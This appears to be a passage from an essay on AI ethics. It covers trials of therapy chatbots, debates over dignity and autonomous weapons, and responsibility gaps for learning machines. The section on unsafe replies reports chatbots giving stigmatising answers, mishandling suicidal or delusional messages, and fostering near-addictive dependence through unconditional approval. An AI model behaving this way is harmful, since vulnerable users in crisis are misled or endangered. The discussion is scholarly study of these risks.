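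Woebot came before chatbots built on large language models, which are trained networks that write new replies word by word. The best-known trial of the newer kind tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College and trained on therapeutic dialogues. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues describe recruiting 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They randomly assigned participants to Therabot or a waiting list, and prompted the Therabot group every day for four weeks to use it. Nearly all of that group did, for about six hours on average.

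Symptoms fell significantly more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the average reductions as 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages measure the change among users over time, so they overstate the chatbot's effect if people on the waiting list also improved, as people with depression often do.

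Colby defended automated therapy as help for people who would otherwise get none, and for them a waiting list is a fair comparison. But it cannot show that the conversation itself caused any improvement, since people on the list also miss the daily attention and the expectation of help. Heinz and colleagues themselves called for one trial with an active comparison and another against in-person therapy of similar length.

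The trial also tested a closely supervised product. Moore and colleagues point out that the trial screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, that a second model watched for crises, and that clinicians read every message Therabot sent. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Dartmouth's researchers warn that such chatbots can become dangerous to users in a crisis if no clinician oversees them. But clinicians who read every message cannot look after several hundred patients an hour, so the trial supports a safer and more expensive service than the one Colby had in mind. People objected to similar monitoring in the 1960s, when they accused Weizenbaum of spying for suggesting that he record their conversations with ELIZA and examine them.

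*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial of 147 adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment, who were divided into three groups. The first used ChatMind, an app built to deliver structured, solution-focused therapy. The second talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third used neither. After three weeks, both chatbot groups scored lower for depression than the third group on a standard questionnaire, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The two chatbots barely differed from each other (d = 0.03).

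The trial was too small to prove that the two chatbots work equally well. Neither produced a significant improvement in anxiety, in well-being or on a second depression scale that also measures how much symptoms disrupt a person's life. Participants knew which group they were in, and some came from an app owned by ChatMind's parent company. Still, if a general chatbot does about as well as one designed for therapy, the benefit may come from putting one's troubles into words. Lederberg had suggested something similar about ELIZA. To test this, researchers would need to add a group that writes about its troubles without getting replies.

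In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants. The average effect was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59, which barely excludes no benefit. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new setting would probably lie, ran from −0.85 to 1.67, so a new chatbot might help a great deal or make people worse. The average also includes trials of more than psychotherapy. One concerned anxiety among students in an English-speaking course, and another used ChatGPT to answer questions from patients about to have knee surgery.

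They also found that chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support worked better than those that helped with specific tasks. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the chatbots closest to the kind of substitution Weizenbaum called obscene help the most.

### Unsafe replies and dependence

Average benefits can hide rare and serious failures. Moore and colleagues looked for such failures by testing language models against some of the requirements for a good therapist that they drew from ten clinical guides and standards documents. They included a summary of the guidance in each model's instructions to make the test fair.

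Their first experiment measured stigma. They gave five models short descriptions of imaginary people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, then asked questions from an American social survey, such as whether one would be willing to work closely with this person or have them marry into the family. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model did so 75% of the time. None of the models showed stigma towards the people with ordinary troubles. These results are hard to interpret, and the researchers acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a patient.

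The second experiment came closer to therapy. The team wrote ten messages that a patient with a serious symptom might send, and placed some of them in the middle of transcripts from real sessions. In one message, the writer has just lost a job and asks about tall bridges in New York; in another, the writer claims to be dead and wonders why everyone is acting normally. The models replied appropriately at most 80% of the time on average, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. For messages about delusions, only about 45% of GPT-4o's replies were appropriate. Commercial therapy bots did worse than GPT-4o overall, replying appropriately about 50% of the time across all the messages, though the team had only ten replies from each bot.

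Companies have since replaced these models, and Moore and colleagues limited their conclusions to systems like those of April 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. They still show why a fall in average symptoms is not enough to meet McCarthy's own standard. Trials that exclude suicidal and psychotic patients cannot show how a chatbot treats them, and a public app cannot reliably keep such patients out.

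The evidence on loneliness and dependence comes mostly from surveys and interviews. Moore and colleagues review a survey of more than a thousand users of the companion chatbot Replika, in which many reported loneliness and some credited the chatbot with stopping them from acting on suicidal thoughts. In an interview study, people valued a chatbot's unconditional approval but found it almost addictive, and felt that they spent too much time with the chatbot. These studies cannot establish whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek them out. The 2026 pilot trial reported no safety incidents, but it lasted only three weeks, which is a short time for dependence to develop.

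### How lawmakers have responded

Therapy chatbots long needed no equivalent of the licence that American therapists must have. A bot on Character.ai, a site where users create and talk to characters, called itself a "Licensed CBT Therapist" and had nearly 20 million chats by the time Moore and colleagues wrote their paper.

Illinois passed the strictest early law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. It forbids companies to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials.

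Other states chose narrower rules that year. Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and Nevada barred companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts.

The Utah and California rules fit McCarthy's approach because they try to reduce particular harms without banning the service. Illinois went further by reserving therapy for people, so its ban would cover even a chatbot that had passed every clinical trial. But the act's declared purpose is to protect patients from unqualified providers, which is a concern about how well the therapy is done. A legislator could have voted for it without sharing Weizenbaum's view that machine therapy would be wrong even if it worked.

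### What a symptom score leaves out

The 2026 pilot trial measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms. Patients rate how often each one bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total between 0 and 27. One item covers feeling bad about oneself or like a failure, so the score partly reflects self-image. But if a patient stopped feeling like a failure and came to think of himself as a mechanism that needed adjusting, his score would improve, while Weizenbaum would say that the treatment had harmed him.

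Therabot's users also rated their therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient and therapist, about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy do. These ratings suggest that users did not feel a machine was processing them, which seems to answer Weizenbaum. But he would probably have taken them as evidence of delusion, because ELIZA had convinced him that even a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Moore and colleagues argue that a real alliance needs a partner with human characteristics, such as an identity and something at stake. A patient questionnaire records only how the relationship feels to the patient, so it cannot establish that the program has these characteristics.

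A better test of Weizenbaum's prediction would assign people at random to a chatbot, to a human therapist using the same method by text, or to a self-help book. Researchers would follow them for a year or more, measuring their symptoms, how far they describe themselves in mechanical terms, and whether they still take their troubles to friends. In a study that Kuta and colleagues cite, therapists shown transcripts of therapy by humans and by machines could tell them apart only 53.9% of the time. If the chatbot's patients recovered as well as the human therapist's but came to see themselves more as objects, the result would strongly support Weizenbaum's prediction. If the chatbot's users turned out like the readers of the book, Lederberg's comparison would look right, and Weizenbaum's claim that the damage happens "necessarily" would be false.

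Even this trial would miss the harm he feared to the wider culture, because that harm would also reach people in the comparison groups, who read the same newspapers and talk to the same friends. Researchers could compare attitudes across countries or over decades, but they would struggle to separate the effect of therapy chatbots from that of all other computers.

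## Whether AI offends human dignity

Critics put several objections to AI in terms of human dignity, including Weizenbaum's fear that machines would change how people see themselves. Dignity can mean a person's bearing, which a patient may feel he loses in a hospital gown. It can also mean rank, as when people say that human beings stand above animals and things. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant used the word for a worth that has no price. We can replace a thing that has a price with something of equal value, but we cannot replace a person this way, so Kant concluded that we must never treat people merely as means. Christians base a similar worth on the belief that God made human beings in his own image.

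In Kant's sense and the Christian one, everybody has the same dignity and nobody can lose it. A machine therefore cannot destroy it, but people who build or use the machine may fail to respect it. Critics of AI have made at least four claims of this kind:

- The self-image claim: AI encourages people to think of themselves as machines. People who think this way lose respect for themselves and for one another. AI therefore does harm even if no machine mistreats anyone. Weizenbaum held this view.
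- The object claim: respecting a person means attending to him as a person. A machine can only process data about him. Whoever lets a machine decide his fate therefore treats him as an object. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes this argument about weapons.
- The human-decider claim: some decisions are legitimate only if they come from someone who could stand in the other person's place. No machine could. People are therefore entitled to a human decision, even a less accurate one. The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend a version of this.
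- The usurpation claim: making a thinking being is God's privilege, or being the highest intelligence on earth is ours. AI research tries to take that place. It is therefore wrong, whatever the machines do. Turing answered a religious version, and Butler's letter contains a secular one.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, an atheist may still want a human judge to decide court cases.

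### Herbert Simon's picture of man

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon described an ant crossing a beach. Its path is irregular because of the obstacles on the ground, but the ant itself may follow a few simple rules. Simon thought the same of people. "A man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", he wrote, and most of the apparent complexity of his behaviour reflects his surroundings. Simon believed this held "even for the whole man". He expected computers to be much the same, which would make them useful for studying human behaviour.

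Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, attacked this passage. He agreed with Simon that computers obey simple laws, ultimately those of Boolean algebra (the arithmetic of true and false), and that it hardly matters whether they are built from relays or transistors. But he saw no reason to infer that people are equally simple. He thought that explaining the whole man by such laws rules out understanding him as an autonomous individual "with deeply internalized values". He then asked, "How does one insult a machine?" An insult hurts only someone who has a sense of his own worth, so if Simon's description were complete, nobody could be insulted.

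Simon has a partial defence, because he proposed to count what a person has stored in memory as part of the environment. His account therefore still includes a lifetime of learned values, but as part of the environment rather than the man. This makes his claim less striking. If everything a person has learned counts as environment, what remains may well be simple, but it isn't what most people mean by a man.

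Weizenbaum also objected that a program can work without being a correct theory of the thing it imitates. He wrote that a typewriter imitates an unresponsive autistic child, because one can type a question and get no answer, but that this does not help anyone understand autism. He therefore thought it premature to draw conclusions about human nature from programs that had only begun to handle language.

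Weizenbaum was disturbed less by AI programs than by how readily people drew conclusions about human beings from them. People had resisted when Galileo, Darwin and Freud each lowered man's opinion of himself, but now educated people were welcoming the news that the brain is a machine. He compared them to a patient who hears his psychoanalyst cough, takes the cough for a humiliating diagnosis and rebuilds his life around it. He blamed this on a habit of letting technology determine which questions people ask. For example, they ask how to make a large data bank safe, but not whether they need one.

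Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of psychology, gave the best reply to the self-image claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977). She argued that AI could counteract the dehumanising influence of the natural sciences. Physics and physiology have no use for purposes, beliefs or meanings, and behaviourist psychologists had tried to do without them too. But a programmer explaining why a chess program moved its knight has to mention the threat represented in the program and the goal the move served, because a list of voltages would not explain the move. Boden concluded that a material system can have an inner point of view on the world that a scientist must take into account. Computational psychology, which uses such programs to study the mind, would then give scientists a reason to take people's purposes seriously.

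Boden and Weizenbaum both opposed the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, whose *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* questioned whether people had any autonomy. In his 1972 article, Weizenbaum thought it strange that engineers valued autonomy in machines at just that time. Boden's argument shows that a computational account of the mind can include what Weizenbaum wanted to protect, but it doesn't show how the public will understand that account. Someone who reads that the brain is a computer may think of a pocket calculator, and will probably never hear about the goals and representations the account describes.

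Weizenbaum came closer to Boden in an interview he gave after 1998. Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, told him that people have long called the heart a pump and said that someone has a screw loose. Weizenbaum replied that such metaphors were only about three hundred years old, but agreed that science needs them and that people do process information. He objected to the words "nothing more than". He gave the example of Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, who said that the brain is merely a meat machine. Weizenbaum pointed out that English, unlike German, has separate words for flesh, which is alive, and meat, which people can treat however they like.

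He believed that describing people as machines could make cruelty easier, as the Nazis' portrayal of Jews as vermin had. Lederberg had argued that Nazism rested on belief in a special life force, not on a mechanical view of man. The vermin example supports the general premise that people find it easier to kill those whose humanity they deny, but it does not refute Lederberg, because vermin are living things. Nobody has shown that thinking of the brain as a machine makes people crueler, and a surgeon who thinks of the heart as a pump does not obviously care less about his patients.

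Lederberg also wrote that the belief that chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce had long delayed the understanding of DNA. If biologists had treated a mechanical explanation of life as an insult, they would have protected an image of man by giving up knowledge about him.

In the interview, Pörksen suggested that people might take pride in what machines cannot do. Weizenbaum called this nonsense because it measures human beings against machines. If human dignity depended on playing better chess than machines, it would have been lost when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

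### Machines that choose whom to kill

The object claim has been examined most closely in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The dignity argument is meant to apply even when such a weapon kills only lawful targets, so it is separate from the question of who is to blame when one kills the wrong person.

Asaro (2012) argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* that killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether to take that particular life. A weapon that matches sensor readings to a target profile does not consider this. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, similarly argued in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that something with neither morality nor mortality should not have power over life and death. He called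 on states to halt the development of autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher disagreed in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016). He thought it makes no difference to the victims' dignity whether a human crew or a machine directs the bomb. For more than a century, gunners have fired artillery over the horizon at people they never saw. Weizenbaum himself had described a modern bomber pilot who never sees the village or the burning children. One can conclude from such cases that autonomous weapons add no new wrong, or that much of modern warfare already treats people as objects.

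In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow explained why the argument is hard to settle. He started from the idea that soldiers owe respect even to their enemies, and that this requires an attacker to be able to see the attack as something he does to another person. That relation is missing if a robot does the killing. But if the robot is only a tool, the officer who sends it does the killing, as he would with a missile, and whether sending it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as with the treatment of the dead. Sparrow admitted that this gave the objection a weaker foundation than many critics supposed, but he still thought it strong enough to justify a ban.

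In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser describe a sociopathic soldier who always obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by killing people. Many of us would object to sending him even if he killed the same enemies as a decent soldier. An autonomous weapon resembles him, since it cannot act for moral reasons either. But part of our unease about the sociopath comes from his contempt for his victims, and another part from the fear that he will stop obeying. A machine feels no contempt, and whether it stays within its orders is a question about reliability.

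The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might come to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they would not shoot out of fear or take revenge on civilians for a dead friend. If he is right, some civilians would die because of a ban imposed for the sake of dignity. His forecast may be wrong, but an objection in principle has to hold even if it is right. I find it hard to see how it could if the difference in civilian deaths were large, and neither Asaro's requirement of human consideration nor Sparrow's appeal to convention sets a limit on how many lives could be lost to uphold it.

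### Whether people are entitled to a human decision

The claim that a human should decide does not depend on what a machine perceives. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expected the usual defence of human judges, that they catch errors machines miss, to weaken as machines improve. They argued instead that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle be tried one day, and knowing this should affect how he decides. A program faces no such risk. Heyns's remark about mortality is the same idea applied to war.

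Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains a limited version of this entitlement. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, for consent and where national law permits.

Lotteries are a difficult case for the claim. From December 1969, the United States used a random draw of birthdays to decide the order in which it called up young men for Vietnam. Nobody weighed each man's case, and many people thought the draw was fairer than leaving the choice to local boards. People sometimes prefer not to be judged. A defender of the claim can answer that a lottery does not judge anyone, whereas a court or an employer does, but this would limit the entitlement to decisions that judge a person.

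*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018), reports nine studies of whether ordinary people share the intuition, using imagined cases from driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred that people make the decisions, even when the machine's decision turned out well. This aversion was linked to the belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Participants were more accepting of a machine that only gave advice or was described as more expert, but their aversion was hard to remove altogether.

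Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) studied how people judge automated decisions about loans, promotions and insurance. The paper's title, *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, comes from a participant's complaint. Some participants objected that the system judged a person by generalising from others, which is close to the object claim. The way a decision was explained affected how fair it seemed mainly when participants could compare several kinds of explanation.

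These experiments predate everyday use of chatbots, but four later studies found a similar aversion. In *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian and Distrust Utilitarian Moral Advisors*, Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) reported that people trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI. Even those who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser. But in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Danica Dillion, Gray and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above that of a *New York Times* ethics columnist. Both findings could hold, because people may like what a machine writes and still not want it to have authority over them.

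None of this proves that anyone has a right to have a human decide, since majorities have held mistaken moral views. If the aversion depends on believing that machines lack minds, it may also fade as machines seem more likely to have them, whether or not they do.

### A place that belongs to God or to man

Turing had answered the charge that building thinking machines usurps God's power by comparing the machines to children. Wiener took the religious question more seriously in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). The title refers to the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life. Wiener described taboos against mentioning God and man, man and the animals, or living beings and machines in the same breath. He thought that scholars who respected all these taboos would gain a reputation for soundness but contribute very little. In his view, an honest clergyman, like an honest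 scientist, should seriously try out forbidden opinions, even if he rejects them in the end.

Wiener then examined two abilities that seem to separate living creatures from machines, learning and reproduction. He defined a learning system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and adjusts the rule to do better on a fixed measure. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that fitted this definition. Such a program gives each legal move a figure of merit, based on factors such as the pieces it would lose and the freedom to move it would keep, and picks the move with the highest figure. With experience, it changes how it calculates the figure. Wiener also argued that machines can make other machines in their own image, so this power does not distinguish a creator from his creatures.

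Wiener compared a man playing against his own machine to God's contest with the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. The Devil is one of God's creatures, so the contest looks pointless if God is all-powerful. But the inventor is only a "limited creator" and can lose to his machine. Wiener did not conclude that building the machine is sacrilege, but later in the book he described a sin in how people use machines. He called it sorcery or simony (the old word for trading in holy things) to use the power of automation for private profit or to unleash nuclear war.

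The Catholic Church has taken a position close to this. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments, presents intelligence as an essential part of how God made people in his image. It also recalls the biblical calling to "till" and "keep" the earth, which gives human invention a legitimate place. According to 9colonne's *The Vatican speaks out artificial intelligence must serve not replace humanity*, the note warns against regarding AI as a person, deifying it, or using it to replace human relationships. These warnings concern how people regard and use AI, so a believer can accept them and still work in an AI laboratory.

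Part of the note's case depends on what machines can do. LaPresse's *Holy See AI is an opportunity but it cannot replace human relationships* (2025) quotes a passage on AI's inability "to replicate moral discernment". A future machine might at least appear to do so, and critics would then disagree about whether that was enough. The belief that people have worth as God's creatures does not depend on what machines can or cannot do.

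Pope Leo XIV has since addressed the subject in an encyclical, a more authoritative letter on Church teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) opens by presenting humanity with a choice between a new Tower of Babel and building a city. In Genesis, the people of Babel set out to build a tower that would reach heaven. The warning, as Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarises it, is about technology that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points, although the image of Babel suggests usurpation.

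Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical* notes that Leo calls for independent audits, transparent algorithms and ways to appeal, rather than a simple yes or no to technology. He presented the encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Leo also warns that a culture of efficiency tempts each person to see himself as a project to optimise. He answers that dignity does not depend on a person's abilities, because God gives it before anyone has shown any.

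This answer also weakens the secular form of the usurpation claim. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to a "post-biological" society of robots, and Weizenbaum told Pörksen that he saw this vision as degrading to human beings. But a cleverer machine could take away human worth only if that worth depended on being the most intelligent creatures on earth. Such a machine might still take people's power, as Butler feared, but that is a reason to worry about control rather than dignity.

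### A machine that decides better than people do

Suppose years of testing show that a program is more accurate than people at ranking emergency department patients by how urgently they need treatment, and at choosing sentences in a criminal court.

In the hospital case, if 1,000 critically ill patients arrived in a year, nurses might place 60 of them too far down the queue, while the program might misplace 40. With those numbers, keeping the nurses in charge for the sake of dignity would make 20 more patients wait too long, and those patients have dignity too. The ranking is not a judgment of anyone's character, and it serves an aim that nearly every patient shares, so most people would probably choose the program if they did not yet know which patient they would be.

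The hospital would still violate patients' dignity if it ranked them by their usefulness to others, however accurately the program measured it. Staff would also violate a patient's dignity if they ignored his report of a change in pain because the program had already ranked him, or if they left him for hours without speaking to him. *Antiqua et Nova* goes further and holds that decisions about a patient's treatment must always remain with a human being. If a doctor approves each ranking without the time or knowledge to question it, the hospital follows this rule in form only.

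Sentencing is a harder case, partly because it is unclear what would make a sentence "accurate". Researchers can check a forecast of reoffending against what offenders later do, but no later event shows whether a sentence was deserved. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He objected that the score drew on data about groups and that the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but ruled that judges may not use such scores to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long.

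The philosopher Antony Duff argues that through punishment the community censures the offender, telling him that he did wrong and calling on him to repent. Even if a program matched the considered verdicts of wise judges and printed that message, the community would not have condemned anyone unless a person was prepared to endorse it. Leo's encyclical makes the related point that an algorithm's error needs correcting, whereas a person's error can begin a profound change. A court that set a sentence from a forecast alone would not allow for that change.

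Dignity therefore entitles an offender to a hearing, to reasons he can dispute, and to a judge who can reject the program's proposed sentence and who condemns him in the judge's own name. It does not obviously entitle him to have the judge, rather than the program, calculate the sentence. Where judges give very different sentences for similar crimes, a prisoner serving two extra years because he came before a harsh judge also has a complaint about how the court has treated him, and he might well have preferred the program.

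## Who is responsible for what a machine decides

In his 1972 article attacking Simon's picture of man, Weizenbaum argued that officials who relied on large computer systems had broken the link between a decision and a person who could be blamed for it, as an offender can blame the judge for an unjust sentence. His examples were the programs that selected bombing targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's computerised war games. Teams of programmers had built these systems over many years, and most of them had left by the time anyone used the result. Officials then acted on rules that nobody could state. "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", he wrote.

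He compared this with his father's habit of ending arguments by saying "it is written". The son could still read the text, imagine its author, work out the author's values and disagree with them. The Pentagon's systems had "no authors" in this sense, so there was nobody to disagree with. Mathlab, a program that solved problems in applied mathematics, was different because it was based on explicit theories. Unless the program contained an error, a user who rejected its answer was disagreeing with mathematics that he could look up.

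Weizenbaum's word "evaporated" suggests that nobody is to blame, but in the same passage he accuses policy makers of having abdicated their responsibility to a technology they did not understand, and people can be blamed for abdicating. He also wrote that a computer scientist, like everyone else, is responsible for his actions and their consequences. His complaint makes most sense if he meant that nobody in the Pentagon would accept responsibility, even though several people there had it.

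His student Ronni Rosenberg repeated the claim in her master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980). She added that some people were already suggesting that the computer should bear some of the responsibility. Like Kuipers, she could not see what this would mean.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim, that in some cases nobody is responsible even if everyone involved is conscientious. His argument runs as follows:

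1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if he has enough control over it. He must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between different actions in the light of them.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that it has acquired from experience, and its makers and operators cannot predict everything it will do.
3. They therefore lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, at least for some of its actions.
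4. The machine is not the kind of thing that anyone can sensibly blame.
5. For those actions, nobody is responsible.

Matthias went through the main programming techniques of his day to show how programmers lose control over their machines. A programmer can read and correct the rules in a traditional program, but a neural network has only weights instead of readable rules. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, weakens the programmer's control further, because the program must make mistakes to learn and may keep learning after it is sold. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

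Today's language models don't fit the second premise neatly, because most of them stop learning before release and their weights stay fixed while people use them. They are still hard to predict, because users can put them in situations that no tester tried. Matthias's argument requires only this unpredictability, so it still applies to them.

### Sparrow's killer robots

Robert Sparrow based an objection to autonomous weapons on responsibility, and later based another on respect. The earlier objection, in *Killer Robots* (2007), starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone is answerable for each death. He argued that an army that kills people without anyone being answerable treats its enemies as vermin and wrongs their families.

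Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It acts for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow then asked who might be to blame.

The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, the army took the risk. And if the aircraft really chooses for itself, its choices go beyond what its programmers built into it. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

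The commanding officer who sent the aircraft is the next candidate. Armies already hold officers responsible for shells that miss. Sparrow thought this was fair because a shell does not choose where to land, but he thought blaming the officer became less fair the more freely the aircraft chose its targets.

The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argued that we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish them, and that punishment has to make them suffer. Switching off or dismantling a machine would not make it suffer unless it had an inner life much like ours. He concluded that sending such weapons to war is unethical.

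Sparrow's argument works only if a machine can be independent enough to excuse the people around it but too simple to be responsible for its own actions. He compared such machines to child soldiers, who make real choices but are not fully responsible for them. The comparison also helps his critics, because adults can be blamed for using child soldiers. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to use children under fifteen in combat. Sparrow could reply that these adults are guilty of using children, but not of every killing the children commit.

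### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

Most critics reject Matthias's inference that people are not to blame for what a machine does if they could not predict it. Someone who lets a savage dog run loose in a park does not know which child it will bite, but he knows it might bite one, and we blame him for taking the risk. Likewise, a company that releases a machine knowing that it will sometimes behave unpredictably is responsible for that decision. Matthias's first premise is too demanding if it requires a person to foresee the particular act, since foreseeing the kind of harm is usually enough for blame.

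The number of times a company runs a system strengthens this reply. If each run has a probability p of causing serious harm, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such case in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each run of a system has a one in 100 million chance of causing harm, a figure chosen only for illustration. Over a billion runs, about ten would be expected to cause harm, and the chance that none would is less than one in 10,000. A company running the system cannot predict which runs will cause harm, but it can be almost certain that some will.

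Some cases remain, such as that of the hospital whose program ranks emergency patients more accurately than its nurses did. The managers knew the program would fail some patients, and they were right to adopt it. If a patient dies because it ranked her too low, her family cannot fairly blame the managers for choosing the safer system. If nobody built, tested or used the program carelessly, there may be nobody to blame. The same could be true if the hospital had adopted a new drug with rare side effects, so the learning machine has not created a new kind of moral problem here, though it may make an old one more common.

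### Paying for harm and answering for it

The law often imposes strict liability, which means that an injured person must show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. Courts have long applied this rule to people who keep dangerous animals. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026, extends strict liability for defective products to software. The directive also allows something close to Matthias's excuse, because a maker can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence.

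Strict liability also suits organisations, which own the machines and have more money than their employees. It determines who pays compensation for the hospital patient's death, but not whether anyone did wrong. Sparrow would not accept that paying compensation shows someone has been held morally responsible for a killing.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate had run several problems together. They distinguished four:

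- A culpability gap, when a machine does harm and nobody deserves blame or punishment.
- A moral accountability gap, when the people involved can no longer understand or explain to one another what they have done.
- A public accountability gap, when citizens cannot get an explanation from the officials who used the machine.
- An active responsibility gap, when designers and users do not realise what they ought to do to prevent harm, or do not feel bound to do it.

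Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. Weizenbaum's concern was closer to public accountability, because he wanted citizens and officials to be able to challenge a decision. A remedy for one of these gaps may do nothing for another. If a ministry compensates people whose benefits its program wrongly stopped, they have their money but still do not know why the payments stopped. Training engineers to think about safety may prevent harm without helping anyone explain a decision already made.

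In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that machines create a gap in responsibility. He pointed out that we hold one another responsible in several ways, by asking for reasons, judging someone's character, or imposing a penalty. He argued that when a machine does harm, at least one of these practices will still have a suitable target, and that sometimes the target may even be the machine, which we can correct or shut down. This last suggestion is the weakest part of his case, because people also repair or scrap a faulty lawnmower without holding it responsible.

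In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asked why a responsibility gap would matter if one existed. If nobody did wrong, nobody escapes deserved blame, and the victim is in the same position as someone struck by lightning. A gap would be harmful if it made companies careless, but the law can deal with that by making them pay. This argument is persuasive for the hospital, where patients share the benefits of the program. It is less persuasive where a company takes the profits of a risky machine and strangers bear the risk, though that complaint is about fairness and may not require a culprit. John Danaher pointed out another danger in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). People who have been wronged want to see someone punished, and if no one deserves it, they may pick a scapegoat.

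### Many hands

Before Matthias wrote, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum had described a different problem in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She asked why it was so hard to find anyone who would answer for computer failures. One reason was the problem of many hands, a term she took from political theory. When dozens of people contribute to a system, each can blame someone else. Her main example was the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed mechanical safety devices found on earlier models, and operators had grown used to ignoring cryptic error messages.

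Nissenbaum thought that people avoided responsibility by blaming the computer. When a bank clerk says that the computer made a mistake, the conversation usually ends, because nobody can argue with a computer and the clerk did not program it. She added that programmers treat bugs as inevitable, and that software companies claim to own their programs but refuse liability for them. She wanted clear standards of care for programmers and strict liability for companies, because she thought institutions had allowed accountability to be lost and could restore it.

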